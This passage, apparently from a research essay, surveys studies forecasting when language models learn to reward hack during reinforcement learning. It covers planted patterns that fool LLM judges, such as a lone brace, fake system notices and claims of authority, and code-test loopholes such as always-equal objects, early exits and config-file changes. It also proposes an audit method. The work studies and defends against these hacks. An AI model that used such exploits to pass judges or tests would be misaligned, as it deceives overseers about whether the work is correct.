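Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the propensities artificially. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they prepared three starting policies so that every pattern had each percentage once. This varied a pattern's propensity between runs while keeping its acceptance rate under a given judge the same.

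There were 36 main runs, each with 300 steps of 256 responses. Three were controls without any planted patterns. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the other 33, and in all 12 the first pattern to take off was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate took off first in only six of the 12, and the one with the highest propensity in two. In five runs, the pattern that took off first had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest propensity.

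This is a strong result, but the 12 runs share only three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. The acceptance rate was nearly as good as exposure at the easier task of separating exploited patterns from the rest. Given one of each, exposure ranked the exploited pattern higher 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the acceptance rate.

Exposure also helps explain why a judge's accuracy poorly predicts its safety. Two of the judges were the fine-tuned model from *From Accuracy to Robustness* and the original model it was made from. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

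None of the three controls led to exploitation within 300 steps, as exposure predicts, but this also means that the successful predictions all depended on planted patterns. A longer run might have led to exploitation, since the policy in *From Accuracy to Robustness* took about 450 iterations to start exploiting its judge.

### Predictions recorded before training

Lyu and colleagues then made predictions for ten further runs before starting them. In six, they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. This is closer to the 1.2% of hacks that Khalifa and colleagues found in their fine-tuning data for code. They chose each pair so that exposure favoured one pattern and either propensity or the acceptance rate favoured the other. The table shows one run for each pair:

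| Planted pattern | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Expected rewards per step | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| Unsupported claim of proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | None |
| | | | | |
| Lone brace | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| | | | | |
| Unsupported claim of proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
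| Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | None |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs, and its onset fell within the predicted range. The ranges were wide, though. The range for the first run in the table was step 44 to step 153. All six onsets came earlier than the central prediction.

In the other four runs, a rule rejected one pattern, as if a developer had repaired that flaw. Exposure correctly predicted which remaining pattern would come first in three of these four runs, while the acceptance rate predicted it in none. Two of the repairs removed the pattern that had come first in the original run, but they delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before another pattern replaced it. A developer who repairs only the most exposed flaw may gain very little time.

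### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues paired runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy for the policy. In seven of the 12 pairs, exploitation occurred on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Some patterns with up to 9.4 expected rewards per step never became common on easy problems.

The judges accepted the patterns equally often on both sets, but they accepted ordinary answers much more often on the easy set. In the first ten steps, the three of the four judges in these pairs that were vulnerable to the patterns accepted 61% to 67% of all responses to easy problems and 19% to 23% of those to hard ones. At these rates, GRPO's advantage formula implies that an accepted exploit gets about 2.6 times as much reinforcement on hard problems as on easy ones. The two sets also came from different mixtures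 of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

A pattern must also do better than the policy's other answers. If the judge accepts it on 30% of problems but accepts 60% of responses overall, training will usually discourage it. Lyu and colleagues therefore also tested a score that takes the average into account:

```
score = propensity · (acceptance rate - q) / sqrt(q(1 - q))
```

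Here q is the share of the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. This score separated exploited from unexploited patterns 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. Most of the improvement came from giving lower scores to patterns on easy problems. The score may also explain why exposure failed in one of the four repaired runs. The judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30% of problems, barely more than the 26% it accepted overall, so the pattern gained little from each attempt.

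### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only which pattern comes first. In six of the main and advance-prediction runs, a second pattern took off later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. "Thought process:" took off 10 steps after the lone brace in one run and 130 steps after it in another, and had replaced it by step 300 in both.

This happens because each response is compared with the others in its group. Early in training, most of the others are ordinary attempts, many of which fail. Once the first exploit fills most of the group, a new pattern can replace it only if the judge accepts the new pattern more often and the policy still produces it. In the first run in the table, the judge accepted the unsupported claim of proof more often than the first exploit, but the policy no longer made that claim, so nothing replaced the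 first exploit.

### How many rewards an exploit needs

Patterns with higher exposure took off earlier. In the main runs, the onset step was approximately 280 divided by the expected number of rewards per step, so a pattern with half the exposure took about twice as long to take off. This fits the earlier calculation that the time an exploit takes to spread is proportional to 1/p when it is much rarer than one per group.

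No pattern with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step became common in the main runs, but this is not a safe level for other training runs. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the word "Tuesday" started with about 0.2 rewards per step and appeared in nearly half of the stories within 100 steps. In the LeetCode experiment in which a model could replace its test function, hacking started with at most 0.23 rewarded hacks per step and became regular after 80 to 100 steps. The formula from the mathematics runs would have predicted more than 1,000 steps for both. Prime Intellect's learning rate was 100 times as high as Lyu and colleagues', which probably explains much of why "Tuesday" spread faster than the formula would have predicted.

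A study of a different task also supports counting expected rewards before training. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained tiny models from scratch on text puzzles in which the familiar tool sometimes stops working. The rare behaviour was switching to the other tool in time. This was the correct response, but an update rule reinforces a rare success the same way even if it is an exploit.

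A run was more likely to learn to switch when more of its groups were expected to contain at least one successful switch. About one run in ten learned to switch when 10 such groups were expected, half did with 35, and nine in ten did with 80. When fewer than 10 were expected, training usually made switching even rarer, because it kept rewarding the familiar tool.

Counting the groups with at least one success worked better than counting successes, because a second success in the same group adds little. With the same 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs learned to switch when the attempts came in groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten did with groups of 256. When the exploit is very rare and the groups are small, the two counts are almost equal because two successes rarely fall in the same group. The number of groups needed is specific to these puzzles, and a lower learning rate made it two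 to three times as large.

### A worked example with two code exploits

Suppose a search finds two exploits in a set of programming tasks. The tests accept exploit A on 90% of tasks, but the policy writes it once in 100,000 rollouts. The tests accept exploit B on 10% of tasks, and the policy writes it once in 1,000 rollouts. Training uses 256 rollouts per step. We assume how often the policy writes each exploit does not vary by task.

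| | Exploit A | Exploit B |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Exposure | 0.000009 | 0.0001 |
| Expected rewards per step | 0.0023 | 0.0256 |
| Average wait for the first reward | 434 steps | 39 steps |

B has about 11 times the exposure of A and a 92% chance of earning a reward first. In a run of 200 steps, B would almost certainly earn at least one reward, while A would have a 37% chance. An attacker would still rank A as the worse flaw because it works on nine times as many tasks.

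An audit that only counted false passes might miss both. Among 4,000 ordinary attempts, B would appear about four times, but there would be only a 33% chance that any of those four passed. If the search has already identified B, the developer can also recognise the attempts in which B failed, and learn how often the policy writes it.

B should therefore come first if the tasks are hard. B fails the tests nine times out of ten, so on average training encourages it only if ordinary attempts fail even more often. On Lyu and colleagues' adjusted score, B stays ahead of A while the policy's average pass rate is below about 9%. Above 10%, training would tend to discourage B, unless the policy learned to recognise the tasks where B works.

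Now suppose B has spread to most rollouts. On the 90% of tasks where B fails, most groups contain no passing program. If the policy writes A on one of these tasks, A will often be the only program in its group to pass and get the largest possible advantage. A can then replace B, because A works on most of the tasks where B gets no reward.

However, A would still appear only about once in 390 steps if its propensity had not changed. To replace B quickly, A would have to become more common as B spread, perhaps because both exploits begin by reading the test file. If A's propensity rose to one in 1,000, it would be rewarded every four or five steps. If training made A rarer instead, it might never replace B.

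### Estimating propensity when the exploit hardly ever appears

Exposure is hard to calculate for an exploit like A because a sample of 4,000 attempts has a 96% chance of containing no examples of it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that such a sample cannot distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from one ten billion times smaller.

EleutherAI tried to solve this problem for code exploits with importance sampling, which makes a rare output more common and then corrects for the change. The group fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on examples of exploits and saved copies of the model during training. The group did not use reinforcement learning, so the model did not learn from reward.

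To make exploits more common, EleutherAI trained another copy of the model to write them without reasoning. When this copy was allowed to reason, it often wrote a natural-sounding argument that led to an exploit. The researchers gave the opening words of these arguments to the model they were studying and let it continue. They weighted each successful exploit by how likely the studied model was to write that opening itself, relative to how likely the copy was to write it.

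They compared the estimates with the exploit rates in ordinary samples:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were between two and five orders of magnitude too low. The first was about one exploit in 300 million attempts, when the actual rate was about one in 3,400. The estimates came close to the measured rates only once exploits were common enough to count directly. The method was noisy enough that some later estimates exceeded 100%.

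The likely reason is that the method's openings were mostly about exploiting the verifier, but many early exploits did not start that way. EleutherAI searched the reasoning before successful exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, the reasoning contained no such words for 62.5% of 56 exploits, compared with 16.7% of 192 at checkpoint 44. The exploits looked accidental at first and increasingly deliberate later.

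Searching for words is a crude way to identify intent, because a model can exploit a test without saying so. But EleutherAI had seen something similar in its earlier reinforcement learning runs, where it reported that many of the apparent hacks were faulty attempts at a real solution that passed because there were too few tests. If the same shift occurs in other training runs, ordinary mistakes will predict the first exploits better than the later ones, and exploits found by an attacker will become more relevant as training continues.

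The trend in the estimates was more useful than their values. EleutherAI tried to predict which kinds of exploit a model would eventually use in more than 10% of its attempts. The slope of the estimates over just the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the kinds that reached this level from those that did not. Predictions based on openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 were no better than chance at the same point.

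This was an easy test, as EleutherAI acknowledges. Six of the 16 cases reached the 10% level, all in the model trained on exploits. Of the ten that did not, eight came from models trained on other data, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model that was learning exploits from models that were not. Only the other two cases tested whether it could identify exploits that would stay rare in a model that was learning other exploits.

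### Whether the model can tell what the tests will accept

A policy's ability to recognise flaws in its tests may also help predict when its propensity to reward hack will rise. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, which found a warning sign about 40 steps before reward hacking became common, measures this ability with direct questions during reinforcement learning.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming-contest problems. The reward tests were incomplete and had three known loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to any value, exit before the tests finished, or add a configuration file that changed how the tests ran. The full tests, which the model never saw, were the standard for correctness.

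The researchers collected wrong programs that passed the reward tests and showed the same ones to the policy at every checkpoint. They asked the policy whether each program solved the problem, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the problem. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The policy's score was the share of programs for which it got at least 4 on all three questions.

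These abilities developed in order. Clear judgements about correctness became common at about step 27, predictions about the tests at about step 47, and explanations of the exploit at about step 103. Reward hacking reached a quarter of rollouts at about step 164. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of rollouts were hacks, the hacking rate 20 steps later was about 5% for those with low scores and 37% for those with high scores.

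However, the questions prompt the policy to look for a flaw and show it a program that already exploits one. Recognising an exploit this way is easier than inventing one. The graders also score answers for clarity and specificity without seeing any test results, so a confident but mistaken judgement about correctness can score highly.

A high score does not mean that the policy will use what it has learned. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had the highest final score of the models tested, 0.82, but hacked in 48% of rollouts, while the main model scored 0.78 and hacked in 65%. In another experiment, the researchers took a policy that was already hacking and replaced the faulty tests with the full ones. Its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, while its score stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the faulty tests 80 steps later, hacking returned to a quarter of rollouts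 in 22 steps, compared with 164 originally.

Closing two of the three loopholes did not end the hacking either. The policy switched to the third, and 60 steps later it was using that loophole in 49% to 61% of rollouts. As in the mathematics runs with one pattern blocked, the fix mostly changed which exploit earned the reward.

### An audit that uses both estimates

We found no study that has tested whether exposure predicts reward hacking in code models. A developer could test this by first searching deliberately for exploits, giving the attacker the same information the policy will have. They would then run each exploit on every task to measure its acceptance rate, and sample the untrained policy on the training prompts to measure the propensity for each exploit. The sample would also show the average pass rate and reveal honest mistakes that pass the tests, which attackers tend to miss.

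This need not take much computation. The 4,000 samples Lyu and colleagues used to measure propensity are about 5% of the responses in one of their training runs. Simple rules could identify the patterns in the mathematics study, but code would require more work because an answer table can look like an ordinary program. Researchers would also need to adapt attackers' exploits to each task, since a table of answers for one problem is useless for another.

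It is safer to multiply the policy's exploit rate by the tests' acceptance rate on each task, and then average the results, than to multiply the two averages. Suppose the tests accept an exploit on 10 of 100 tasks, and the policy writes it in 1% of rollouts on those tasks and never on the others. The average exploit rate is 0.1% and the average acceptance rate is 10%, so their product is 0.01%. But every exploit the policy writes passes, so the true rate of passing exploits is 0.1%.

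Exploits also need narrow definitions. Lyu and colleagues found that the acceptance rate of a single string differed from the average for its pattern by up to 67 percentage points. "Hard-coding" is probably too broad a category for code, because a program that copies the visible answers and one that returns zero for every input will pass on different tasks.

Even a careful audit leaves substantial uncertainty about rare exploits. If an exploit never appears in 4,000 samples, its propensity could still be as high as 0.075%. At 256 rollouts per step, an exploit with that propensity that the tests always accept could be rewarded an average of 0.19 times per step, about as often as "Tuesday" was before it spread. The audit would also miss any exploit that the attacker doesn't find and that doesn't appear in the sample.

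The audit would also miss cheating that ends in a correct program, such as copying the fix from a project's history. It also wouldn't reliably predict when hacking would begin, because that also depends on the training recipe and on chance, as Deng and colleagues found.

Exposure changes during training, as the later takeovers in the mathematics runs show. The developer could update the forecast by sampling the policy again every few dozen steps and recalculating each exploit's exposure. If the tests stay the same, the developer would not need to remeasure the known exploits' acceptance rates, but would have to search again for exploits that only the improved policy can write.
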